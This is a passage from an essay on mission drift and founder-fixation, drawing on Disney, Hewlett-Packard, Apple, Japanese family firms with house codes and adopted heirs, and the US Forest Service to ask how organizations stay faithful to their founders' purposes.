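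According to the Roundtable's guide, the Duke Endowment still gives in the same categories and largely in the same proportions. Its trustees now support foster care and adoption instead of orphanages, and they fund rural clinics and home visits as well as hospital buildings. These changes look like adaptations, and Duke's explanations probably helped, because trustees who know why Duke chose orphanages can recognize a modern substitute.

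The effect of the annual reading is less clear. Francis of Assisi also ordered regular readings of his Testament, and a pope still set it aside. Duke combined the reading with narrow purposes, fixed shares and paid trustees, so we cannot tell from his endowment which of these mattered. The guide also comes from an organization that wants donors to copy him.

The Daniels Fund in Denver appears to have corrected its course after it began to drift. Soon after Bill Daniels, a cable television entrepreneur, died in 2000, critics accused the fund of moving away from what he would have wanted. Its leaders went back to original documents and the details of his life to decide which changes he would have liked, then narrowed the discretion he had left them. Monastic reformers had done much the same with their founders' texts. The fund's leaders could have read their own preferences into the record,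 but they searched it only a few years after Daniels died, when people who had worked with him could still correct them. Moody and Peng's account relies on an article in the Roundtable's magazine.

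## Disney and Hewlett-Packard after their founders

A foundation can make the same kinds of grants for decades because it has no customers to lose, but if a company keeps selling what its founder sold, people may stop buying. This can happen through founder-fixation, in which successors make decisions by guessing what the departed founder would have done, even though conditions have changed. They repeat the founder's past answers without the judgment that produced them.

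This is a different failure from mission drift, because the successors are trying to be faithful. Suppose a restaurant owner becomes known for serving whatever the local boats caught that morning, usually cod. After she dies, the local cod disappear, and her children import frozen cod to keep her menu. They have preserved her dishes but not her way of choosing them. Whether they have also drifted from her mission depends on whether it was to serve cod or to serve fresh fish.

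### Disney after Walt

Walt Disney died in December 1966 without an obvious successor. Snopes notes that he made little or no plan for the business, which he left to his brother Roy, and rejects the popular legend that he left a film telling each of his executives what to do for the next five years. Walt had given seven leading producers a financial share in their projects, hoping one would emerge as his heir. A Forbes journalist argued in July 1967 that this could never have worked, because Walt's forceful personality and insistence on perfection stopped the producers from asserting themselves.

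The company did well at first. International Management (1970) reported that within three years its sales rose from $116.5 million to $148.4 million and its net income grew by 27%. A decade after Walt's death, Time called the company "bigger and richer than ever". But much of the money came from things Walt had made or planned, such as re-releases of *Bambi* and *Pinocchio*, Disneyland, and the Florida resort he was working on when he died. With assets like these, the company could run short of new ideas for years before its profits suffered.

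Roy died in 1971. The executives who then ran the company, Donn Tatum, Card Walker and later Walt's son-in-law Ron Miller, had all worked closely with the brothers. Real Leaders' *5 Lessons for Following a Legendary Leader like Walt Disney* reports that they commonly asked "What would Walt do?" when making decisions during the 1970s. It argues that Walt would no doubt have changed with the times, but nobody could know how, and his executives knew only "the Walt of 1966".

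Walt's nephew, Roy E. Disney, resigned in 1977, complaining that the company "continues to make and remake the same kind of motion pictures", according to mikehughes.tv's *Disney* (2024). In 1980 a new head of television, William Yates, said Disney had to keep doing different things. He then turned old Disney films into three television movies and three series that lasted six episodes each. Walt had disliked sequels and hated repeating himself, so if trying new things was part of his purpose, his successors abandoned that purpose when they copied his work.

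Disney's share of the American box office fell from 7% in 1976 to 4% in 1981, according to American Film (1982), although the studio still had occasional hits such as *The Rescuers*. By 1984 the whole company's annual profits had fallen 30% from the $135 million it earned in 1980, as Time's *Disney Whirl* reported, and attendance at Walt Disney World was falling too. Some of the failures were imitations of Walt, but *Tron*, which led to a $10 million write-off, was an early experiment with computer animation.

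### Eisner and Wells

The low share price attracted Saul Steinberg, a New York financier, who bought 6.3% of the company in 1984 and kept buying. Disney's directors paid him a premium to give up his shares. Roy E. Disney and the Bass brothers, a family of Texas investors, then pressed the board to replace Miller. In September it appointed two outsiders, Michael Eisner from Paramount as chief executive and Frank Wells from Warner as president.

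The film division went from an operating loss of $33 million in 1983 to a profit of $130 million in 1987, according to *The New and Successful Disney* (1988), an admiring opinion column in the Los Angeles Times. In 1988 Disney led all Hollywood studios at the box office. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the value of the company's stock rose from $2 billion in 1984 to an estimated $16 billion five years later.

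Disney began to change before Eisner and Wells arrived, which weakens the case that founder-fixation had been the problem and that the company recovered because neither man had worked for Walt. Miller had already started the Touchstone label for older audiences, and its first film, *Splash*, cost $11 million and took in $69 million, according to the Disney Food Blog (2023). In a 1984 letter to shareholders, reproduced by Progress City USA, Eisner and Wells said that Miller and his chairman, Ray Watson, had "clearly set the right track". New managers often flatter their predecessors in such letters, so the success of *Splash* is stronger evidence that the change had already begun.

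Some of the improvement also had little to do with new ideas and came from charging more for Walt's creations. The 1988 column credits the managers with realizing that nothing could substitute for Mickey Mouse or Snow White. They raised admission prices at the parks and put the characters on far more merchandise, and customers kept paying.

Under Eisner, Disney departed further from Walt's practice of making family films than it had when its executives kept asking what he would do. It released adult comedies such as *Ruthless People*, although a separate label, Touchstone, kept them apart from the Disney name. According to Real Leaders, today's executives ask a better question, "Would Walt approve?" That question leaves them more room, because Walt might have approved of many films he would never have thought of making. But they still have to guess the answer, which gets harder as people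 who knew him die.

### Hewlett-Packard and the HP Way

William Hewlett and David Packard founded Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 1939 to make electronic measuring instruments. In 1957 they wrote down corporate objectives, including ones for profit, customers, growth, employees and citizenship. People called these objectives, and the customs that grew up around them, the HP Way. Managers agreed on goals with their staff and let them work out the methods. The company shared its profits with employees, avoided long-term debt, and tried not to hire people for short-term work and then dismiss them. During a slump in 1970, most employees took a 10% pay cut and every second Friday off so that HP could avoid layoffs.

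HP's objectives mostly left open what the company should make, so its managers had less reason than Disney's to keep repeating old products. The founders were also around for a long time to correct those managers. Packard remained chairman until 1993. Around 1990, he and Hewlett decided that committees were slowing the company down and pressed the chief executive, John Young, to give authority back to the divisions.

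Carly Fiorina, who came from the telecommunications company Lucent, became the first outsider to lead HP in 1999. HP had already decided to spin off its original instruments business as Agilent. Fiorina featured the founders' original garage in her advertising and promised to preserve the best of HP while reinventing the rest. She thought people were using the HP Way as an excuse for slow decisions. In the summer of 2001 she asked employees to accept voluntary pay cuts, and more than 80,000 agreed. A few weeks later she announced 6,000 layoffs.

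That September she proposed to buy Compaq, a rival computer maker, for about $25 billion in stock, and expected to cut about 15,000 jobs. Walter Hewlett, William's son, voted for the deal as a director and then led the campaign against it. He argued, mainly on commercial grounds, that shareholders would own less of a profitable printer business and more of a low-margin personal computer business. David W. Packard, the other founder's son, appealed more directly to the HP Way, arguing that the founders had never based a strategy on treating employees as expendable. Fiorina replied that the founders had repeatedly changed HP's business and would not have left it as it was.

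The pay cut of 1970 was evidence for the view of Packard's son, and the founders' own move from instruments into calculators and computers was evidence for Fiorina's. On 19 March 2002 shareholders approved the merger with 51.4% of the votes cast. The founders' families and foundations held about 18% of the shares and mostly opposed the merger, so a clear majority of the other votes favored it. Walter Hewlett alleged in court that HP had improperly won over Deutsche Bank, one of its shareholders, but a Delaware judge rejected the claim.

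The dispute resembles the later uses of Henry Ford II's resignation letter, which people with opposite aims quoted in support of what they already wanted. It is not a clear case of founder-fixation, because neither side seems to have reached its position by guessing what the founders would have done. *Life After Death*, Sharma's 2016 doctoral thesis, found the same habit at HP and Apple. In the short term, succession mattered less than one might expect, because both companies were already preserving their founders' teachings and rites. Over the longer term, people kept invoking the founders' missions in arguments about change, so the routinization of charisma was never settled. Sharma worked largely from public texts, which can show how people argued but not what persuaded them.

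In *Becoming Hewlett Packard* (2017), Robert Burgelman, Webb McKinney and Philip Meza treat HP's history as a series of transformations in which each chief executive had to work with what the last one left. This account fits Fiorina's reading of the founders better than her opponents'. McKinney is not neutral, however, since he was an HP executive and helped lead the integration of Compaq.

Fiorina's successors kept some of the symbols and customs but not the reluctance to lay people off. Mark Hurd, who replaced her in 2005, soon cut about 15,000 jobs and later reduced the share of revenue spent on research. Meg Whitman, who took over in 2011, moved executives into cubicles, in keeping with HP's old informality, but also cut tens of thousands of jobs. In 2015 she split the company in two.

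Whether this was drift depends on why the founders avoided layoffs. If they only wanted to attract and keep good engineers, a later leader could replace the policy with another that did the same. If they also wanted a company that gave people secure work, HP had abandoned part of its purpose by 2005 at the latest. HP's objectives listed both profit and employees, and in 1970 the founders found a way to avoid choosing between them.

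### What Jobs told Cook

Apple co-founder Steve Jobs handed the company to Tim Cook in August 2011 and died that October. At a memorial later that month, Cook told employees that Jobs had advised them never to ask what he would do and to "just do what's right", according to Benton's *Steve Jobs Told Cook 'Just Do What's Right'*. In a fuller account excerpted by Longreads, Cook recalled Jobs citing Disney, where people kept asking what Walt would have done after he died, and "the business was paralyzed".

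Jobs is a weak source on Disney. He was eleven when Walt died, and he joined Disney's board only in 2006, after it bought his animation studio, Pixar. The evidence that Jobs advised Cook not to imitate him also comes mostly from Cook, who benefited from the advice because it left him free to do as he thought best. However, Cook's story has stayed much the same for fifteen years, and he first told it to people who had known Jobs well.

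Cook could follow the advice and still keep some of what Jobs believed. Burleigh reports in *Tim Cook says late Apple cofounder Steve Jobs gave him this advice* that Cook told CBS this year he had kept Jobs's habit of debating every idea and his insistence on refusing a thousand projects to concentrate on one. These are ways of making decisions, so an executive can use them on a product Jobs never saw, just as the children in the restaurant could have kept asking what the boats had brought in.

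Apple's revenue grew from $108 billion in 2011 to more than $416 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple's next era* (2026). This growth does not show that the advice worked, because Cook inherited the iPhone, and Disney also grew richer for a decade after Walt's death by selling what he had left. Analysts told the newspaper that Apple had suffered from "incrementalism" and that Cook had produced nothing comparable to the iPhone, despite the success of the Apple Watch and AirPods. Some investors worried that Apple had fallen behind in artificial intelligence. People made similar complaints about Disney in the 1970s, when its executives supposedly thought too much about their founder.

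### Former chief executives who stay as chair

Cook stepped down on 1 September 2026 in favor of John Ternus, Apple's head of hardware engineering, and gave him similar advice, according to Entrepreneur. But Cook remains on the board as executive chairman. AppleInsider's *Tim Cook has no intention of interfering with the John Ternus era* (2026) reports that Cook has said he does not intend to meddle and wants to spare Ternus from dealing with governments.

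Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, examined this arrangement in 181 successions at American computer hardware, software and electronics companies between 1994 and 2006. The old chief executive was still chair a year later in 39% of cases. For up to five years after each succession, they measured how much the company changed the shares of revenue it spent on advertising, research and general overheads. They also counted the businesses it bought and sold and the senior executives who joined and left.

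| Type of change | While the predecessor was chair | In the first year after the predecessor left |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in spending | Smaller | Larger |
| Businesses sold | Fewer | More |
| Senior executives leaving | Fewer | More |
| Senior executives joining | No clear effect | More |
| Businesses bought | No clear effect | Fewer |

When the predecessor was chair for the whole year, shifts in spending were about 24% smaller (a coefficient of −0.28 on a log scale). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 4% to 40%. New chief executives could apparently add to what their predecessors had built but had trouble undoing it. Company performance also stayed closer to its earlier level when the predecessor remained chair. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Quigley and Hambrick found that keeping the predecessor as chair limited large gains more than large losses.

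Boards may keep a former chief executive on because they want little to change. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for earlier performance, forced departures and outside appointments, and by modeling which predecessors were likely to stay. The burst of change after the predecessor left also suggests that the new chief executive had been waiting to act. But the statistical model used whether the predecessor was a founder to help predict who stayed. This assumes that founders affect later change only by staying, which Disney and HP give reason to doubt.

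The study measures strategy, not purpose, so less change could mean less drift, less adaptation or both. It also does not show whether chairs rejected proposals or successors withheld them to avoid giving offence. Withholding them would resemble founder-fixation, except that the successor could ask the predecessor. The effect was not clearly stronger when the predecessor had founded the company, but founders made up only about a quarter of the observations, so the test could easily have missed a difference. A later study by Cummings, Eggers and Wang, summarized in Walton College's *Above Board*, suggests that independent directors can reduce the constraint on change while keeping the former chief executive's experience.

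### Founders or markets

Disney and HP may have struggled because their markets changed, whatever their leaders thought about the founders. American Film pointed out that a falling birthrate had left Disney with fewer young fans, and that those fans wanted more sophisticated films. Founder-fixation could still have contributed, since it does harm only when conditions change. The disagreement is over whether a company less attached to its founder would have done better in the same market.

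At Disney it probably would have. *The Industry at the Dawn of the Decade*, a chapter of Stephen Prince's history of 1980s Hollywood, reports that US box-office revenue rose from $2.8 billion in 1980 to $4 billion in 1984. Disney's films struggled in the same years. In the next chapter, *Merger Mania*, Prince cautions that ticket sales stayed roughly flat at just over a billion a year, but the audience had not shrunk, and other studios were attracting more of it. Families would still go to the cinema for the right film, as they did in 1982 for Universal's *E.T.*, the biggest film of the year, about a boy who befriends an alien.

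However, one blockbuster is weak evidence of how an ordinary family film would have done. Don Bluth, an animator who left Disney in 1979 to make his own family films, had both hits and failures. Eisner's success is also inconclusive, because many of his early hits were for adults. He may have freed the studio from Walt's old answers or moved it out of a declining market.

The market explains more at HP. Computer makers in general suffered in 2001, and Agilent is a useful comparison because it inherited the HP Way but sold different products. Its chief executive responded by cutting pay across the company, much as the founders had in 1970, but he still announced 8,000 layoffs before the end of the year. HP's layoffs that summer are therefore poor evidence that Fiorina had abandoned the founders' values. The Compaq merger is better evidence because she chose it.

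Comparing companies in the same industry and the same years, as in Quigley and Hambrick's study, would separate the effects of leadership from those of the market better than any single company's history. Researchers would also need to measure how often executives deferred to a dead founder, which is harder to find out than who chaired the board. For Disney, records of the projects it turned down would help. If executives rejected films because Walt would not have made them, and other studios then succeeded with similar ones, founder-fixation damaged the company. If similar films failed at other studios too, the market is the better explanation.

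## Japanese family firms, house codes and adopted heirs

A Japanese merchant with no suitable son could adopt a grown man, often by marrying him to a daughter, and train him for years before handing over the business. Some large Japanese companies have chosen leaders in much the same way since the Second World War. Walt Disney, by contrast, hoped that one of seven producers would emerge as his heir, and none did.

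### The household and its head

The custom makes sense because Japanese families thought of the business as belonging to the *ie*, or house, rather than to the person running it. Mandai (萬代), in *近世日本の強制隠居慣行*, a study of forced retirement in early modern Japan, defines the ie as an organization with its own name, property and trade, which venerates its ancestors and aims to continue across generations.

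The living head of a house was only a temporary trustee. Under a merchant's house code from Edo, now Tokyo, he was to treat the family's wealth as something earlier generations had left in his care. In 1831 a village headman, Miyaoi Yasuo, gave farmers similar advice, writing that the ancestors who had built up a house were like its master and their descendants like his clerks.

### Adopting an heir

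Membership in the ie did not strictly depend on blood, so an outsider could join it and become its head. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual adoption as a contract between adults. The adopted man takes the family's name, pledges loyalty to its ancestors and expects to inherit. The new parent need be only a day older than he is. In Weber's terms, he has two claims to succeed, because the old head chose him and the law made him a son.

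Families adopted heirs when they had no son or thought their own son unfit. Anthropologists found that adopted sons had displaced biological ones in roughly a quarter to a third of the families they studied.

Suzuki Motor shows how long the preparation could take. In 1958 the head of the family, Shunzo Suzuki, adopted a 28-year-old former bank employee, Osamu Matsuda, who married his eldest daughter. Osamu joined the board five years later and became president in 1978, after his elders had had twenty years to watch him work. He was the fourth adopted heir to run the company. He later passed over his own son for a son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono, whom he considered more capable, but Ono died in 2007 and Osamu took charge again. Osamu's son became president in 2015.

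Adoption gave the head of a family far more candidates than his own children, although he could still pick the one most like himself, as Western boards may do. It could also be painful for the family. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an anthropologist's account of a mother who could hardly bear to see her son passed over, and of a daughter who thought adopted husbands were necessary but that a family could never fully trust them.

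### What the codes fixed

Many houses also wrote down rules for their successors. *鴻池善右衛門家の家訓について* (Miyamoto 宮本, 1964) describes a code that the founder of the Kōnoike house reportedly issued in 1614. Its opening article told his descendants to obey the law, honor their parents, live modestly and work hard at the family trade, but did not name the trade. The Kōnoike began as sake brewers and became some of Osaka's leading bankers. Other articles dealt with religious rites, servants and quarrels, and one forbade going to banquets to arrange loans.

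The Mitsui code of 1722 was more concerned with authority. Mitsui Takahira, the founder's eldest son, left it as a testament for the related families that ran their shops and money-changing business together. It required each family's head to follow the head of the whole group, and set out the consequences of refusing.

The Sumitomo family's rules dated from the seventeenth century. *Dealing with Revered Past* (Sasaki, Kotlar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the firm reworded them in 1891, dropping specific references to the copper trade and keeping general advice, such as not to make risky investments for a quick profit. That advice applied equally well to a copper merchant and a large financial concern.

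The 32nd head of Kongō Gumi, an Osaka firm of temple builders, reportedly wrote a code in the early nineteenth century telling carpenters to learn reading and arithmetic, drink moderately and give honest estimates.

Some codes did try to keep the business itself from changing. In 1802 Yamanaka Hyoemon II, whose family traded in bowls and had recently started brewing sake, left his son ten instructions, including never to speculate on the price of rice and not to change occupation. The son went on to make soy sauce, lend money to samurai, and trade in silk and medicine. He obeyed the instruction not to change occupation if it only barred him from abandoning the old trade, but not if it meant he should stick to what he knew.

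By the early twentieth century, outside advisers were drafting house constitutions. Fukuda (福田, 2013), in *井上馨と貝島家家憲の制定*, describes one that the statesman Inoue Kaoru prepared in 1909 for the Kaijima, a coal-mining family. Inoue modeled it on constitutions he had worked on for the Mitsui and the Mōri, a family of former feudal lords. He wanted to settle how the relatives would run their joint business and share its profits, so they would not quarrel after the founder had made his fortune.

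Most of these codes gave much more guidance on how the head of the house should behave than on what he should sell. In this they were closer to Hewlett-Packard's objectives than to Albert Barnes's instructions for his pictures. An heir could therefore follow a code through large changes in the business, but could not use it to judge which changes went too far.

### Removing an unfit head

Early modern Japan had few laws defining a household head's powers, so enforcement fell mainly to his relatives. Under the Mitsui testament, a family head who defied the group's leader and neglected the business could face forced retirement or confinement in Ise, the family's home province, if a council of kinsmen agreed. A 1744 code by Mitsui Takafusa extended these penalties to any head who misbehaved, including the group's leader, and required his relatives to warn him before confining him.

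Within about twenty years, the family used these powers against Takafusa's eldest son, Takaharu, who had run up debts and spent heavily on pleasure. The relatives let him leave at his own request, with a share of the property, but he went on borrowing and spending. Four months later they expelled him completely, with the agreement of 83 senior clerks.

Other houses used milder methods. In 1815, relatives and senior employees wrote five extra rules for Yamanaka Hyoemon IV, who had taken over at 21, in poor health and with little talent for management. The rules required him to keep the accounts, stay in at night and learn which servants were good.

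Feudal lords faced similar treatment. In 1753 the chief retainers of Andō Nobutada, whose extravagance had damaged the finances of his domain, locked him in a room of his Edo residence. The shogun's government later punished men on both sides of the dispute, though not for the confinement, and ordered Andō to retire in 1755.

Mandai argues that such cases were common enough across Japan to influence heads who were never removed, and that these heads worked hard and lived frugally partly because relatives were watching. That seems likely, though cases gathered from surviving documents cannot show how often families acted.

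This was a strong corrective, but it protected the house more than any particular purpose. Mandai uses "misconduct" to mean things like crime, neglect of duty, dissipation, business failure and loss of rank. A head who made the family rich in a trade its founder despised would probably have been safe. The relatives lived off the same property, so they had much more reason to notice debts than to object to profits.

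### Adopted heirs and profits

Mehrotra and colleagues asked whether choosing heirs in this way produced better-run companies. Of the 1,433 nonfinancial firms listed on Japanese exchanges between 1949 and 1970, they had enough data to follow 1,367 from 1962 to 2000, or until the firm delisted. They used family trees and company histories to work out how each leader was related to the previous one. They grouped adopted sons, sons-in-law, and men who were both as "non-blood heirs".

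The researchers compared these firms with companies in which the founding family no longer had a leading role or a large shareholding, adjusting for industry, year, size, age and debt. Return on assets, which is profit relative to what a company owns, averaged 4.6%. Tobin's Q is the company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

| Who ran the firm | Difference in return on assets (percentage points) | Difference in Tobin's Q |
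|---|---|---|
| Founder | +1.16 | +0.11 |
| Non-blood heir | +0.90 | +0.08 |
| Blood heir | +0.34 | +0.06 |
| Professional manager, with the family still a large shareholder | +0.05 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Firms run by non-blood heirs returned 0.56 percentage points more than those run by blood heirs, a difference of about an eighth of the average return. They were not clearly ahead on Tobin's Q or on growth in sales or employment. The founders' results overstate how well founders do in general, because a company that reaches the stock exchange in its founder's lifetime is already unusually successful.

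Blood heirs also did better than professional managers in family firms on most measures, although studies in other rich countries usually find that inherited control hurts performance. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that adoption improved the blood heirs too. Families could replace the least able sons, and the others had to work harder to avoid being replaced. Ambitious managers might also work harder if they could hope to join the family.

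These comparisons cannot show that the heirs caused the profits, so the researchers also examined 425 successions, 42 of them to non-blood heirs. For each, they compared the firm's average performance in the two years after the handoff with its average in the two years before. The change in return on assets was 2.2 points more favorable under non-blood heirs than under blood heirs, and 3.0 points more favorable than under professional managers. Tobin's Q did not change significantly, perhaps because investors already knew who would take over.

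A head might still choose a different kind of heir when he expects profits to rise. To address this, the researchers predicted each choice from facts he could not easily change as he prepared to leave, such as whether he had a son, and used the predictions in place of the actual choices. Non-blood heirs still did better on return on assets, except compared with families that sold their shares. The method assumes that having a son affects later profits only through the choice of successor, which is debatable because a man without a son may run his company differently for years before he retires.

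### What survives the critique

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, question both the statistics and the explanation. They point out that the study dropped, without explanation, 117 successions that came within seven years of an earlier one. A five-year gap would have been enough to keep the two-year periods from overlapping.

The study controlled for whether the old head was over 65 but not for how long he had served. This omission could matter because chief executives' results tend to worsen after several years in office, which leaves an heir who follows a long-serving head more room to improve the firm's results. If non-blood heirs more often followed such heads, they would look better than they were. The critics did not have the data, so they could show only that this bias was possible.

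The critics also doubt that adoption had much to do with it. They checked seven men the original paper named as examples. Four had married into the family without being adopted, and the other three were adopted before 1962. Changes to the civil code in 1947 had removed much of the ie's legal basis. Japan still registered more than 79,000 adult adoptions in 2000, but they attribute many such adoptions to inheritance tax, which is lower when a family divides its property among more heirs.

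This objection weakens the explanation more than the result. Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant difference between adopted sons and sons-in-law who were not adopted, and they suggested that arranged marriage might work just as well as adoption. But a family can bring in a son-in-law only if it has an unmarried daughter who will accept him, so if families had relied on marriage alone, fewer sons would have had reason to fear being replaced.

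The critics' other explanation is that talented managers would rather marry into healthy firms than failing ones, while the son of a very rich family may prefer to live on his dividends. Companies run by non-blood heirs did have 45% more assets than those run by blood heirs, and the families owned larger stakes. This could explain why such companies were more profitable to begin with, but it explains less well why profits rose after the handoff.

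The strongest evidence against an advantage for non-blood heirs comes from later research. Takuji Saito found that between 1990 and 1998 family firms run by sons-in-law had a lower Tobin's Q than those run by sons, and that both did worse than non-family firms. Another study, which Saito co-wrote, split its whole period into three and found that firms run by non-blood heirs had higher returns than non-family firms only from 1962 to 1985. Arranged marriages became much rarer over these decades, and a daughter who marries for love doesn't choose her husband for his ability to run the firm.

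Companies led by non-blood heirs therefore seem to have been more profitable on average over the whole period, though most of this advantage probably dates from before the mid-1980s. The heirs may have caused it, but the best evidence for that comes from only 42 successions. Legal adoption itself seems to have added little.

None of these figures measures mission drift. A son-in-law who doubled the company's profits by closing the founder's workshop would count as a success.

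### New uses for old statements

Sasaki and colleagues came closer to studying fidelity by asking what happens to a house code when the company changes strategy. They collected 190 codes from 110 firms, written between 1549 and 1946, and got access to archives or staff at 25 of the firms. Some had forgotten their codes, usually after a merger, a breakup or the sale of the original business. Most of the others kept a connection to the past in one of three ways.

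**Elaborating** means rewriting a statement while keeping part of it. Tsunekichi Okura, who made the sake brewer Gekkeikan one of the largest in Japan, set down his principles in 1935, including thrift, care of the ancestors' graves, kindness to employees and making the best sake in Japan. In 1997 his great-grandson reduced the company's philosophy to quality, creativity and humanity. This version dropped thrift and care of the graves. It added creativity, which Tsunekichi had not listed but had practiced by building the industry's first research laboratory.

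**Recovering** means replacing the current statement with an older one from the archives. The head of Kimura Uheibei, a kimono maker with shrinking sales, revived the founder's motto, which translates loosely as "changing without changing". He took it to mean that the company should never change the essence of its product. He said an earlier head had replaced it in the twentieth century with a more cautious motto about keeping business "long and thin". Sasaki and colleagues were told that this earlier head, an adopted son, probably wanted to mark a break in the family line. If so, adoption had made him less attached to the founder's words.

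Tokyo Keizai University used the same method in 1992, when deregulation exposed it to more competition. Its leaders went through the many writings of its founder, Kihachiro Okura, and adopted two mottos based on them, "Forward Forever" and "Honesty and Responsibility". In 2006 they built a new curriculum around the first motto and ignored the second. A former president explained that they did this because the first fitted the reform.

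**Decoupling** means keeping the old statement and adding a separate one for other purposes. In 2016 the head of the Yamanaka firm, which was losing money, gave employees a new philosophy about serving customers, sellers and society. He keeps a copy of the 1802 will near his desk and reflects on it once a month, but he does not use it for daily decisions because, he said, dead people wrote it.

All three methods let current leaders decide which parts of the founder's advice still apply. Some of their choices, such as Gekkeikan's, look like adaptation. But the evidence comes largely from the leaders themselves, who gain authority by claiming continuity. Sasaki and colleagues could not check the kimono maker's story against the original records. They didn't think this mattered, because they were studying how leaders create a sense of continuity, but judging drift would require knowing whether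 the story was true. Only one of the 25 firms, the cotton-towel maker Eirakuya, presented its old code as unchanged and still in force, and the researchers could not tell whether it had used the code for three centuries or had recently revived it for publicity.

### Kongō Gumi and the firms that lasted

The Kongō family lost Kongō Gumi in 2006, three years after the Los Angeles Times' *14-Century-Old Japanese Firm's Longevity Secret* presented the firm as a reminder that businesses with focus can survive almost anything. The firm had borrowed heavily to invest in real estate during the 1980s boom, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Ancient Origins' *Kongo Gumi*. Property prices then collapsed, and from 1998 demand for its temple work fell sharply as people gave less money to temples.

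In January 2006 the construction business and most of the employees moved to a new company owned by Takamatsu, a large builder. The old company kept the real estate, changed its name and filed for bankruptcy in July with debts of about 4 billion yen. The carpenters still work in eight semi-independent groups. In 2020 only one member of the Kongō family was still on the staff, according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted by Open Culture. She was a daughter of the 40th head and held the title of 41st head.

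At Kongō Gumi, age, profit and fidelity to the firm's purpose did not go together, though writers on old Japanese firms often treat them as if they do. The firm's financial ambitions were greatest in the 1980s, when it strayed furthest from carpentry. It kept building temples after it had become insolvent and the family had lost control. The takeover rescued the founder's purpose if that was to build temples, but if it was to maintain the house of Kongō, the firm failed in 2006.

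Kongō Gumi's age depends on whether one treats it as the same company after its bankruptcy. Hiragana Times' *The World's Oldest Company Is in Japan* (2026) still ranks it as the oldest, with a founding date of 578. In the traditional story, Prince Shōtoku had its first carpenters invited from Korea, though by the usual dating he was about four years old in 578.

The same magazine puts the number of Japanese companies more than a century old at about 49,000, the most of any country. Studying only these companies to learn why they lasted invites survivorship bias, because the count leaves out the companies that failed. If Japan had 100,000 companies a century ago, about half have survived, but if it had two million, fewer than one in forty has. We therefore can't tell from the count alone how likely a company was to last.

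The bias also affects explanations of why firms last. Many old firms have house codes, but of the 110 firms whose codes Sasaki and colleagues collected, 49 no longer existed. Someone who interviewed only the 61 surviving firms might conclude that the codes had preserved them, because they would not learn that the other 49 had codes too.

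## Purposes written into statutes and corporate charters

A Japanese merchant's relatives could confine him for ruining the family, but outsiders had little say in whether he followed the house code. Lawmakers and company founders can give a purpose legal force. The US Forest Service works under acts of Congress, the German lens maker Carl Zeiss under a foundation's statute, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic under corporate charters filed in Delaware. In each case, people with the legal power have changed either the text or what the organization does under it.

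### The Forest Service's founding letter

When the Department of Agriculture took over the federal forest reserves on 1 February 1905, its secretary, James Wilson, sent Gifford Pinchot, the forester who would run them, a letter of instruction that Pinchot had drafted. Officials were to decide local questions on local grounds, consider the dominant industry first and avoid sudden changes. Where interests conflicted, they were to seek "the greatest good of the greatest number in the long run". *The 1905 Use Book for the Forest Service* (2010), a post on a forest policy blog, reprints the passage and asks readers whether the agency still lives up to it.

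The letter was a founding text, but the charter was an act of 1897, in which Congress said the reserves were to protect forests, secure water supplies and furnish timber. Neither text explains how to weigh a sawmill's needs against those of a town downstream or of people not yet born. Pinchot soon confirmed grazing as another legitimate use, without specific authorization from Congress.

### How distant rangers came to decide alike

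*The Forest Ranger* (1960), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, is a study of five ranger districts in different parts of the country. Each ranger managed a large area far from headquarters, among loggers and ranchers whose goodwill he needed. Kaufman thought such pressures could easily have made the districts' practices diverge, yet the rangers mostly made the decisions their superiors would have wanted.

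Kaufman traced this to the way the agency chose, instructed and watched its staff. It hired mainly from forestry schools, stressed the hardships of the job to discourage unsuitable applicants, and filled senior posts from within. A detailed manual covered most of the decisions a ranger would face. Rangers kept work diaries, which inspectors could compare with official reports and with the forest itself. The agency also moved rangers regularly to keep them from "going native", as Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* puts it. Kaufman concluded that after some years, most rangers wanted to do what the manual required, and their superiors seldom had to give them direct orders.

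The agency expected conformity from rangers' families too. According to the Forest History Society (2018), supervisors considered a wife disloyal if she would not help with her husband's work, and rangers with uncooperative wives tended not to stay long. Some wives bought tools with their own money when Washington refused to send more. Emma McCloud handled most of her husband's correspondence during his thirty years of service.

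Five districts cannot represent the whole agency, but they show that staff can resist the kind of local influence that Selznick found at the Tennessee Valley Authority. But in *Let's Look Again*, a reply to a critic many years later, Kaufman recalled that he had warned in the book of "the hazards of managerial success", because an agency with so much agreement among its staff might have trouble adapting when its surroundings changed. He added that later events had justified the concern.

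### More timber, then much less

In 1940 loggers cut less than 2 billion board feet of timber in the national forests. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick.) They cut about 9 billion in 1960, the year Kaufman's book appeared, and nearly 13 billion in 1987. Builders needed lumber for houses after the Second World War, private companies had already cut much of their own timber, and Congress and successive administrations wanted the national forests to supply the rest.

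For most of this period, the agency still hired foresters, inspected their work and transferred them. The methods that had helped rangers protect young forests now helped them meet timber targets. Kaufman's system could keep one district from straying from the others, but not prevent headquarters from leading them all in a new direction. Cistercian visitors had a similar weakness because they compared abbeys with one another.

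Whether the boom was drift is debatable. Supplying timber was one of the purposes in the 1897 act, but Pinchot's phrase "in the long run" is hard to reconcile with cutting faster than a forest can regrow. The small harvests of the early decades are weak evidence of restraint, because private companies had plenty of timber then and did not want the government to compete with them.

Opponents of the logging briefly succeeded in enforcing the founding statute. The Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, sued over clearcutting (felling every tree in an area) in West Virginia's Monongahela National Forest. In 1975 a federal appeals court agreed that the act of 1897 let the agency sell only dead, mature or large trees that its staff had marked individually. In response, Congress replaced that restriction the next year with the National Forest Management Act, which allowed clearcutting under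 certain conditions and required the agency to consult the public on its plans.

Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, found that environmental laws and public involvement had opened up the relatively closed Forest Service of the 1950s. Their subtitle describes the change in the ranger's world as one from "simplicity and homogeneity to complexity and diversity". The agency had hired wildlife biologists and other specialists, partly because the new laws required expertise that foresters lacked.

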